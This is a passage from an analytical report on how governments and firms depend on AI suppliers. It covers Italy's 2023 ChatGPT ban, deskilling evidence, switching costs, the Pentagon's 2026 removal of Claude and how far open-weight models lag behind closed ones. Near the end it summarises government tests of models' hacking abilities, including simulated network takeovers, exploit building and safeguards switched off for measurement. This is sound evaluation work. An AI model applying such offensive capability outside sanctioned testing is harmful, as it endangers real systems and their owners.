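This spread partly reflects real differences in adoption. Within the EU, the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Survey wording also contributes. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said they used it. When the bureau asked about any business function, the figure rose to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI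 and Employment*. The figure is higher still when people are counted instead of firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, puts the share of individuals using generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025.

Whatever the level, growth has been fast. The German share rose by 11 percentage points in a year and the Finnish share by 17.

Nearly every rich country's government uses AI somewhere. In OECD data for 2023 and 2024, 35 of 36 member governments used it, with 86% using it for internal processes, 75% in public services and 36% in policymaking. Germany and the United States did not take part, and a country counted as a user if it applied AI to even a single activity. A newer survey of 60 economies, described in the World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* in September 2026, found that 44% of governments' internal use consisted of individual officials using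 AI for small tasks such as summarising a document.

### Using AI and needing it

A firm counts as an AI user even if one manager drafted one email with a chatbot, and losing the chatbot would barely affect that firm. The Census Bureau's longer questionnaire, sent out between November 2025 and February 2026, gives a better idea of how deeply firms use AI. Tabarrok reports that 64% of the firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it. Only 10% said it performed a task that an employee used to do. Of those firms, 7.1% said AI had taken over a large number of tasks, up from 2.4% two years earlier.

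A fifth of American firms used AI, a tenth of those had handed it an employee's task, and 7.1% of that tenth had handed it many. Multiplying these shares suggests that about one firm in 700 might struggle without AI. This estimate is crude because it misses firms built around AI from the start, which never had an employee to replace. It may also be off because only about 10% of the businesses approached returned the questionnaire, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Even if the true number were ten times higher, most of the economy could have stopped using AI in early 2026 and carried on.

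### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy had a small AI cutoff in 2023. After its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, the company blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy from 31 March until 28 April. ChatGPT was then only four months old, so the episode is dated, but it is one of the few cases in which a country abruptly lost an AI service while its neighbours kept it.

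Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the ban's effect on programmers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They used hourly records of code produced by more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, and compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries to exclude effects common to all of Europe. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that hide a user's location rose at the same time, which suggests that many programmers spent those two days getting round the block.

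A year later, the same economists got a different result using daily data on more than 36,000 users. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% fall is better known, but the newer study is larger and a better guide, and it doesn't show a general collapse in productivity.

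Investors seem to have taken the ban seriously. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to the technology returned about 9% less than shares in less exposed ones. One month without a chatbot can't explain a gap that large, since losing an entire month's profit would take only about 0.6% off the value of a company worth 15 years of profits. Shareholders may have feared a long ban or stricter regulation to come, or the estimate may be large by chance because few Italian firms are listed.

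Italy's block on ChatGPT mainly shows how people react to losing a tool. They lose some time, find a workaround and go back to work. The block can't show what would happen if people lost an AGI that was part of a process or made the decisions, because four months after ChatGPT's release hardly anyone had given it those roles. It was also easy to get around. OpenAI still served anyone who appeared to be abroad, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy.

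### The argument that dependence on AGI would go deeper

Some writers expect AI to create a deeper dependence than any earlier import. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* calls AI the operating system of modern economies and ranks dependence on it above dependence on oil, partly because so few companies control the supply. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, argues that a factory deeply integrated with one foreign model would have no outside options left, whatever its contract promised. Put as generally as possible, the argument has four premises:

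1. AGI does work in every sector.
2. Organisations then lose the staff and skills that it replaces.
3. They cannot rebuild those quickly.
4. The service they lost is also what would have helped them build a replacement.

In the formula for the annual loss, wider use raises the share s, and the disappearance of staff and skills lowers σ, the ease of replacement. If all four premises held, a cutoff would therefore cause large losses immediately and for years afterward.

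### Work in every sector

AGI could by definition do most of the mental work in any industry, so most industries could come to depend on it. Firms use today's AI much more narrowly. Bonney and colleagues find that American firms with AI most often use it for sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and least often in production, distribution and sourcing. More than half use it in three business functions or fewer. A firm that lost its AI at this stage would write worse advertisements but could still make and deliver its goods. Just Security's description of AI embedded in power grids, hospitals and defence fits where the technology may be heading better than it fits the average user today.

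One reply is that payments and timing signals already run through every sector. Almost every firm needs to be paid. Mobile networks use the time broadcast by navigation satellites to synchronize their masts, grid operators use it to compare measurements taken far apart, and stock exchanges use it to timestamp trades. The loss of a service can also stop work even if the service does only a small part of it. Card payments are a tiny part of a shop's costs, but if the terminals fail and customers carry no cash, the shop can't sell anything.

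This reply is correct about breadth, so breadth alone can't make AGI a special case. AGI differs in how many jobs would have to be replaced. A timing signal does one standard job, and a good local clock can do it for hours or days at many sites. AGI would do thousands of different jobs, from choosing audits to scheduling nurses, and would be unusually hard to replace with people because they would need a separate workaround for each job. It might be unusually easy to replace with another AGI if the target could find a seller, since one model of similar ability could take over all those jobs.

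### Lost staff and lost skills

Few firms have cut staff because of AI so far. In the Census Bureau's questionnaire of late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7% reported no effect on their total employment, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives in their four countries saw no effect from AI on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. Those executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years. On these figures, an organisation that lost its AI in 2026 would usually still have the people who did the work before.

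However, these averages mostly describe light users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms were more likely to say AI had reduced employment if they used it in more business functions or had invested more in adapting their operations to it. After controlling for those two factors, the paper found no such link with workers' use of AI for their tasks. This pattern is what one would expect if AI has to become part of a process before anyone loses a job to it, but the correlation doesn't prove that deep integration causes the cuts.

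An organisation can also lose capacity by not hiring, even if it dismisses no one. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, their employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused, because interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic affected some of the same jobs. If AI did cause it, firms were hiring fewer of the people who would have become their experienced staff in ten years.

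Sometimes AI does work that no employee did before. Eleven percent of American firms with AI told the Census Bureau that it had introduced a task nobody had been doing. Brazil's Alice system, which looks for signs of fraud and error in public purchasing, reviewed nearly 191,000 acquisitions in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, according to the OECD. If Alice stopped, Brazil would have no laid-off inspectors to rehire. It would go back to checking fewer purchases more slowly, as it managed to do before, though dishonest suppliers would notice the reduced scrutiny.

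Skills can fade even in people who keep their jobs and practise every day. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Around the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

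Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The AI may not have caused all of the decline. The doctors did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may have changed too. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Unless the AI made them worse while it was running, something about the patients or the work must have been different.

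Autopilots have done most of the flying on airliners for decades, so airline pilots are a useful example of how people's skills hold up when they rely on automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and turned the automation off in stages. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand had mostly survived, even in those who seldom practised. But many had trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is worrying for dependence on AGI, because AGI would take over the thinking.

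Both studies concern one profession and a narrow set of tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how much skill a tax ministry would lose. But they make it plausible that people's skills decline while they stay in their jobs. If the AI caused the decline in the Polish study, it did so in about three months, among doctors who still did part of their work unaided. An official who had not judged a case alone for five years would probably do worse. Nobody measured whether, or how quickly, the Polish doctors would recover their skills if the centres removed the AI.

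### How long rebuilding takes

The longer an organisation has relied on AI, the longer it takes to rebuild its staff, even if its use of AI has stopped growing. Suppose the tax ministry began with 1,000 caseworkers, 8% of those remaining retire each year, and the ministry replaces none of them. It can train 100 recruits a year once it starts rebuilding. After five years it has about 660 caseworkers left and needs about three and a half years to get back to full strength. After ten years it has about 430 left and needs nearly six years. To train more recruits at once, it would need more of the experienced officials who have retired.

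In an extreme case, the American nuclear weapons programme needed a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish old warheads. The government had last made it in the 1980s, had kept few records of the process, and had since lost almost all the staff who knew how to make it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2009 that the trouble with Fogbank had cost $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year. The United States relearned the process, but it had plenty of money and was not working to a deadline set by a foreign power.

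Most office work is easier to recover than Fogbank. Recently retired officials can come back, tax law is in print, and a ministry in an emergency can accept less accurate decisions, for instance by paying all refunds below a certain amount without checking them. So the premise looks weak two years after a ministry adopts AGI but strong after twenty, which gives a supplier that wants leverage a reason to wait.

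### Rebuilding without the AI

The last premise is the most unusual. A country that loses its oil supply still has engineers who can work on the shortage, but one that had left most of its engineering to AGI would lose much of its ability to solve the problem along with the service. In the tax ministry, the system that stopped also maintained the ministry's software, and it may be the only thing that ever read all of the code. Caffarra's factory has a similar problem, because a model embedded there would need to take in the company's processes, know-how and customer history to work.

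Electricity grids already have a version of this difficulty. Many large power stations need electricity to start, so grid operators pay certain plants to keep generators that can start on their own. After a complete blackout, the operators use these plants to start the others, a procedure called a black start. AGI users could prepare similarly by keeping a weaker model of their own, good documentation and a few people who understand the systems.

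The premise is persuasive only if the target loses nearly all capable AI at once, and it adds little if the target loses one provider. When the Pentagon set out in 2026 to replace Anthropic's Claude, it could turn to other American models, and the US order of June 2026 took away two frontier models but left many others running. A model somewhat worse than the lost one can still write code, read old files and train new staff. Open-weight models would be a likely source of such help if the target had the computers to run them.

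### Slow adoption, and people who stay in charge

A broader reply is that few governments and firms will let themselves get into this position. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that useful technologies spread only as fast as people and institutions change, which is far slower than invention. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. On this view, AI will take decades to reach the core of important organisations, and people will supervise it throughout.

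The OECD finds that governments use generative AI mostly for low-risk help to staff and prefer supporting human work to automating decisions. EU data protection rules also limit automation by giving people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made by automated processing alone. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

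But having a person in charge provides less protection than it seems to. An official who approves 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The ministry can truthfully say that a human makes every decision, but if the AI stops, that official may be able to handle only ten cases a day. Human oversight protects citizens against bad decisions if the overseer has time to think, but protecting the ministry against a cutoff would require enough staff to do the work without AI, and hardly any organisation would keep paying them once the AI was doing it.

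The evidence for slow adoption is also becoming outdated. The OECD's figures cover 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own, and the German and Finnish figures show that firms changed a good deal between 2025 and 2026. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, slow adoption only delays dependence. It might also deepen it, because a workforce that shrinks through retirement over twenty years would cause little alarm.

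Governments also have reasons to adopt AI faster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) argues that countries without frontier AI companies should compete at adapting foreign models to their governments and economies, and it warns against waiting for a home-grown alternative that never comes. It does not settle what arrangements could guarantee access. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country could supply every part of its own AI, from minerals and chips to models. No supplier could cut off a government that avoided foreign AI altogether, but that government would go without the benefits every year rather than risk losing them in some years.

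A government can also take a middle course and pay to keep some of the old capacity. The tax ministry might retain 100 of its 1,000 caseworkers and have them settle a tenth of the cases without AI, at about a tenth of the old wage bill. This would keep their skills in use and leave the ministry with people who could train recruits. But after a cutoff, the ministry could at first settle only a tenth of its cases.

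## What it costs to change AI supplier

The tax ministry can insure against a cutoff by keeping a tenth of its caseworkers or by being able to hire a different AI provider. If it could move to an equally good model over a weekend, the minister could let the four-day deadline pass and lose almost nothing. The switching cost is the money, time and performance lost in such a move, and most of it comes from what the ministry has built around the model.

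### What the ministry would have to change

The programming interface is the easiest thing to change. It is the format in which the ministry's software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Several large providers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, and routing services such as OpenRouter sell access to hundreds of models through one interface. Changing models can then mean editing a few lines of code.

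Prompts, the written instructions sent to the model with each request, take longer to adapt. Prompts for reading a tax return may run to many pages, because staff add a sentence whenever the model makes a mistake. A new model makes different mistakes, so the prompts need revising. In *PromptBridge*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt tuned for one model often did substantially worse on another model than one tuned for that model. They also built a tool that does much of the rewriting automatically, so this work may come to take less time.

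To check that the new prompts work, the ministry needs tests, such as a few thousand old tax returns with the correct decisions attached. Without them, it would learn about the new model's errors from taxpayers' complaints. These tests work with any model, so a ministry that keeps them up to date has done part of the switch in advance.

The ministry has more to move if it uses agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and email. The software around an agent controls which tools it may use, when it must ask permission and what happens after an error, and developers adjust all this to how a particular model behaves. Connecting the tools has become easier since Anthropic published a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, in late 2024 and its main rivals adopted it. An agent's stored memory, the notes it keeps about earlier cases, is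 easy to move if it consists of text files on the ministry's computers. If the provider holds the memory, the ministry may lose that too in a cutoff.

Some customers also pay for a fine-tuned model, which the provider has trained further on the customer's examples. With a closed model, the provider normally keeps the resulting parameters. A ministry that changes supplier still has its examples, but it has to pay for the training again and repeat the tests.

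Security approval and contracts can delay a change of supplier for reasons that have little to do with how the model works. A government usually checks a supplier before letting it handle confidential records, and public purchasing rules can require a tender that lasts months. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has limited how long a cloud provider can make a departing customer wait, but it doesn't speed up the approval of the next provider.

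Finally, staff know their old model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that people may keep checking for the old model's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. She expects the heaviest users to have the most trouble because their ways of working are the most customised.

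For a ministry that uses AI as a chatbot, changing supplier takes little technical work, and most of the time goes to approval, purchasing and retraining. If the ministry uses agents for longer tasks, moving its prompts, agent software and memory takes more work. Approval is probably slower too, because a system that can issue refunds needs closer checking than one that drafts letters.

A small loss of quality also matters more on a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time with its old model and 98% with the new one. Its chance of finishing a ten-step task without error falls from 90% to 82%, and its chance of finishing a 100-step task without error falls from 37% to 13%. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the drop would be smaller in practice, but a switch that chatbot users don't notice could still make a long-running agent unusable until developers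 had retuned it.

### How often users switch

OpenRouter's customers can switch between models without changing interface. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that new models there gained users quickly and that their usage settled within weeks. Many apps used several models at once. Some new models mainly took users from rivals, while others mainly attracted new use, so customers evidently did not regard all models as interchangeable.

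*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same platform, points the same way. It analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Most groups of new users drifted away from a model within months, but about 40% of those who adopted Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet around launch were still using it in the fifth month. The study attributes this to these models being the first to do some job well enough for those users. People who choose a routing service are more willing than most to change models, so both studies probably understate how much users tend to stay with a model.

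Businesses switch less. In a survey of about 150 technical leaders that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published in mid-2025, 11% had changed provider in the past year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had changed nothing. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in showing that customers are loyal. It is also hard to tell from these figures whether the other 89% could not leave or had no reason to, because both groups behave the same way until somebody cuts off the service or orders them to move.

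### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Defense Department received such an order in 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had refused to let the department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a firm from defence contracts, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

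Claude had been the first AI model to operate on the department's classified networks. Staff used it to search large data sets, summarise intelligence and write software. It was also part of Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Even so, the military's dependence was fairly limited. Kahn told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and that Claude had no connection to weapons.

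Hegseth allowed six months, until 27 August. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* disclosed a memo of 6 March that gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's technology. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), a nearly identical memo on 2 April restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that units could ask for more time only for critical national security work with no viable alternative.

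The people doing the work expected the switch to be slow. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models themselves was simple, but Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month just to begin the transition in operations against Iran. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. In the meantime, some staff went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers complained that they would lose the agents they had built, and some officials stalled because they expected the Pentagon and Anthropic to settle.

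Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude before they could replace it. Software firms build on one another's products, so a company can depend on a model without having bought it. Breaking Defense reported that the Air Force's research laboratory gave its contractors about three weeks to search their systems and report what they found. Smaller firms could move faster. Within days of the ban, an investor in defence start-ups said that ten of his companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

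The Pentagon easily found suppliers to replace Anthropic. OpenAI announced an agreement covering classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and Elon Musk's xAI also gained access to them. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified work (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Generals also began calling small AI firms they had previously ignored (Stone, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, 2026). For unclassified work, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal at the end of August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

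On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved months earlier. He told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. In October the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to 吳 (2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*), several people told the BBC that Claude had remained in use until early October, including for operations against Iran, and a former official said that removing it would be painful because such tools are not "plug and play". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the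 Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

Michael was defending his policy and Sankar was defending his product, so neither is a neutral judge of how well the new models work. The timing is better established. The move took about seven months, a little longer than Hegseth had allowed and much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had feared certification would take. The department approves its own systems and can hurry when its leaders want it to, and any government that had lost its supplier could do the same.

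The removal did not cover the whole US government. The National Security Agency was using Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and a presidential memorandum in June allowed a waiver for it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

The courts are still divided over the designation, which Hegseth made under two laws. In late August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one version and blocked Trump's government-wide ban, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind the measures "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*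 (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably agree.

### How the Pentagon's position differed from a target's

The Pentagon left its supplier, which is much easier than being cut off by one. It chose the date, postponed it twice and kept using Claude in the meantime. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A seven-month move takes mainly staff time if the old model keeps running until the new one is ready, but a user cut off on the first day also goes up to seven months without the work the model was doing.

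The US government did worry that a supplier's AI might become unavailable. The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. Under the June memorandum, vendors need the government's approval to disable, degrade or modify AI that the military relies on, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports. A ministry in another country that buys from the same American companies can't impose that rule on them.

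Michael also said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. Defense One (2026) reports that the department now wants several models and has asked cloud companies to make it easier to switch between them. This would make its next switch cheaper, and any government can copy the approach. But the Pentagon's new suppliers are all American, and depending only on American suppliers is much riskier for other governments than for an American department.

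### Another model, another firm or another country

Moving to another model from the same firm is easiest, because the contract, the approval and most of the software stay the same. Users do it regularly as providers retire old models. This is enough if a government restricts particular models, as the June 2026 order did, but it doesn't help if the firm stops serving the user altogether.

Moving to another firm in the same country takes more work, and the Pentagon's seven months are a rough guide to how long a large, cautious organisation needs. The move protects the user against a quarrel with one company, a bankruptcy or a long technical failure, but a foreign user is still exposed to the companies' government, which can restrict all of them with one rule. In January 2025, for example, the United States published a rule that restricted exports of the parameters of any sufficiently large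 closed model, whichever American company had trained it. The rule did not cover ordinary use over the internet, and the government withdrew it in May before most of it took effect.

A ministry that buys from three American firms may therefore be much less safe than it thinks. Suppose each firm has a 5% chance of failing the ministry in a given year for reasons specific to that firm. If those failures are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about one in 8,000. If there is also a 2% chance that Washington orders all three to stop, the chance of losing all of them is at least one in 50. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, the three firms would count as one supplier. Adding a fourth American firm would hardly lower the risk.

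A customer can escape such an order only by moving to a provider in another country. Nayara did this within days when it moved its email from Microsoft to an Indian company. Frontier AI customers have few alternatives, since the United States and China control most of the computing power. A European ministry could turn to a Chinese provider, but its security service might refuse to approve one for tax records, and the switch would give China the leverage that the United States had lost. France's Mistral would be easier to approve, though its models have trailed the best American ones. Either provider would also need enough spare computing power to serve the ministry.

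A country can therefore find it easy to change AI supplier ordinarily but very hard in the week when it needs to. Surveys and usage data can't show this, because they record switches that nobody was trying to prevent.

### If there were only one AGI project

A supplier would have the most power if a single project had built AGI and nobody else were close. This could happen if one company used its own AI to speed up its research and pulled far ahead, or if a government merged its leading laboratories while other countries lagged. The tax ministry could have perfect tests and portable prompts, but they would be useless without a second AGI to move to, so switching would cost as much as building one. This is not the situation in late 2026, when several American companies are competing closely and Chinese ones are following.

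A country that built its own AGI would pay for the project and bear the losses from the cutoff until the project succeeded. If the cutoff lowers annual output by 10%, and a replacement takes four years and costs 15% of a year's output at the start, the total is about half a year's output at a 5% discount rate. If the country can never build a replacement and never adapts in other ways, the loss continues indefinitely and comes to two years' output. In this example, the supplier could demand up to four times as much from a country that could not build AGI as from one that could, even if both used it equally.

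The two-layer formula doesn't work when there is only one supplier. In the earlier example, the loss rises from 26% when one coalition controls 95% of the supply to 37% at 99% and 50% at 99.9%. At 100%, the formula predicts that all output stops, which can't be right because countries produced plenty before they had any AI. The formula assumes that some AI is indispensable, so with a sole supplier it is better to estimate directly what the country could still produce without AGI.

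Nobody knows what building AGI would cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) projected in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars each by 2027, excluding most of the failed experiments that precede a successful run. Many governments could find the money, but they would have more trouble getting the chips, the researchers and any methods the leading project had kept secret. The supplier's government might also control chip exports. The leader could keep improving its system, so a country that took four years to match one version might still be far behind.

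On the other hand, once someone had built AGI, everyone else would know it could be done, and secrets tend to leak. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, partly because spies had given it the American design. A country with many talented engineers and its own chip industry might catch up in a few years, but most countries have neither.

When Russia lost SWIFT and Huawei lost Google's services, both could build substitutes from known technology. But Russia had trouble getting foreign banks to join, and Huawei had trouble getting app developers to join. Satellite navigation was technically harder to replace, even though the physics was well known. China launched the first satellites of its BeiDou system in 2000 and completed the global version in 2020.

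If only one project had AGI, the hard part of changing supplier would be building a replacement. A country that built its own AGI could use it in the tax ministry the same month, without waiting for any foreign bank or developer to adopt it. Until then, it would have to rely on people and weaker models.

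## Older and open-weight models as a fallback

A weaker model helps after a cutoff only if the supplier can't withdraw it along with the best one. Suppose the tax ministry uses its provider's newest model and counts on the same provider's model from last year as a reserve. The provider runs both on its own machines and can switch them off together. The June 2026 order named only two models, but the US government could have named more. Providers also retire old models when few customers use them, so the reserve might disappear even without a dispute.

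An open-weight model stored on the ministry's own computers avoids this problem. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that such models come with "no undo button", because anyone can go on copying and sharing the weights. They present this as a danger, since criminals keep their copies too, but a government that fears a cutoff wants this permanence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can rely on such a model staying the same, because no provider can change or discontinue it.

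Storing a copy of an open-weight model is easy. AMD (2026) puts the weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, at about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single 2-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. The ministry should download the weights before a crisis, because companies own the websites that host them, and a government can order those companies to remove the files.

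### How far behind the open models are

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified the first day a publicly available closed model reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

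Part of this lag comes from waiting for the next release, because by this measure an open model falls one day further behind every day until somebody releases a better one. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, reported that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

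Open models may not always be furthest behind in cybersecurity. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level with a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and with one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. It therefore lagged more in general ability, the opposite of Epoch AI's pattern. A difference of two or three months between estimates may reflect the choice of tests as much as the models.

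Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The ministry's tax cases are private too, so its own tests might show a larger gap than the published indexes do.

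Raschka notes that the laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. That would matter to a country competing with the laboratories' home state, but it wouldn't change what the tax ministry would lose in a cutoff, because the ministry never had access to those models.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

A lag in months doesn't show which jobs the weaker model would fail to do. AISI and CAISI provided better evidence in July 2026, when they tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Part of the test measured the ability to work through a long chain of steps without help, which a tax agent also needs.

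In that part, each model tried to take over a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts and could read and write up to 100 million tokens in each. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models, had reached step 11.

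The other part used 41 recently discovered flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The models had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the most serious result was the ability to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the strongest models achieved it for about 20. K3 completed some of the earlier stages and scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

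For a user who needs finished work, the average number of steps completed understates the gap. K3 got about 60% as far as the best models, but it completed the whole attack in only one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. If an unfinished job is worth nothing, K3 was about 15% as useful as those two. These success rates are rough because they come from so few attempts.

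The test may also exaggerate what an ordinary customer would lose. AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to find out the most the models could do, and customers normally can't switch them off. The network was also easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

The results are already somewhat dated. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on practical tasks, including long ones. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot selected these figures to advertise its model, but Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports a similar result from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. It gave K3.1 Pro a score of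 55, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Opus 5.5.

Moonshot also deliberately made the open version of K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing security-related material from its training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The released model built working attacks for 81.0% of the flaws in Moonshot's own test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. Moonshot gave the models source code and a hint for each flaw, so the 81.0% can't be compared with K3's zero out of 41.

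### Running a model for a whole government

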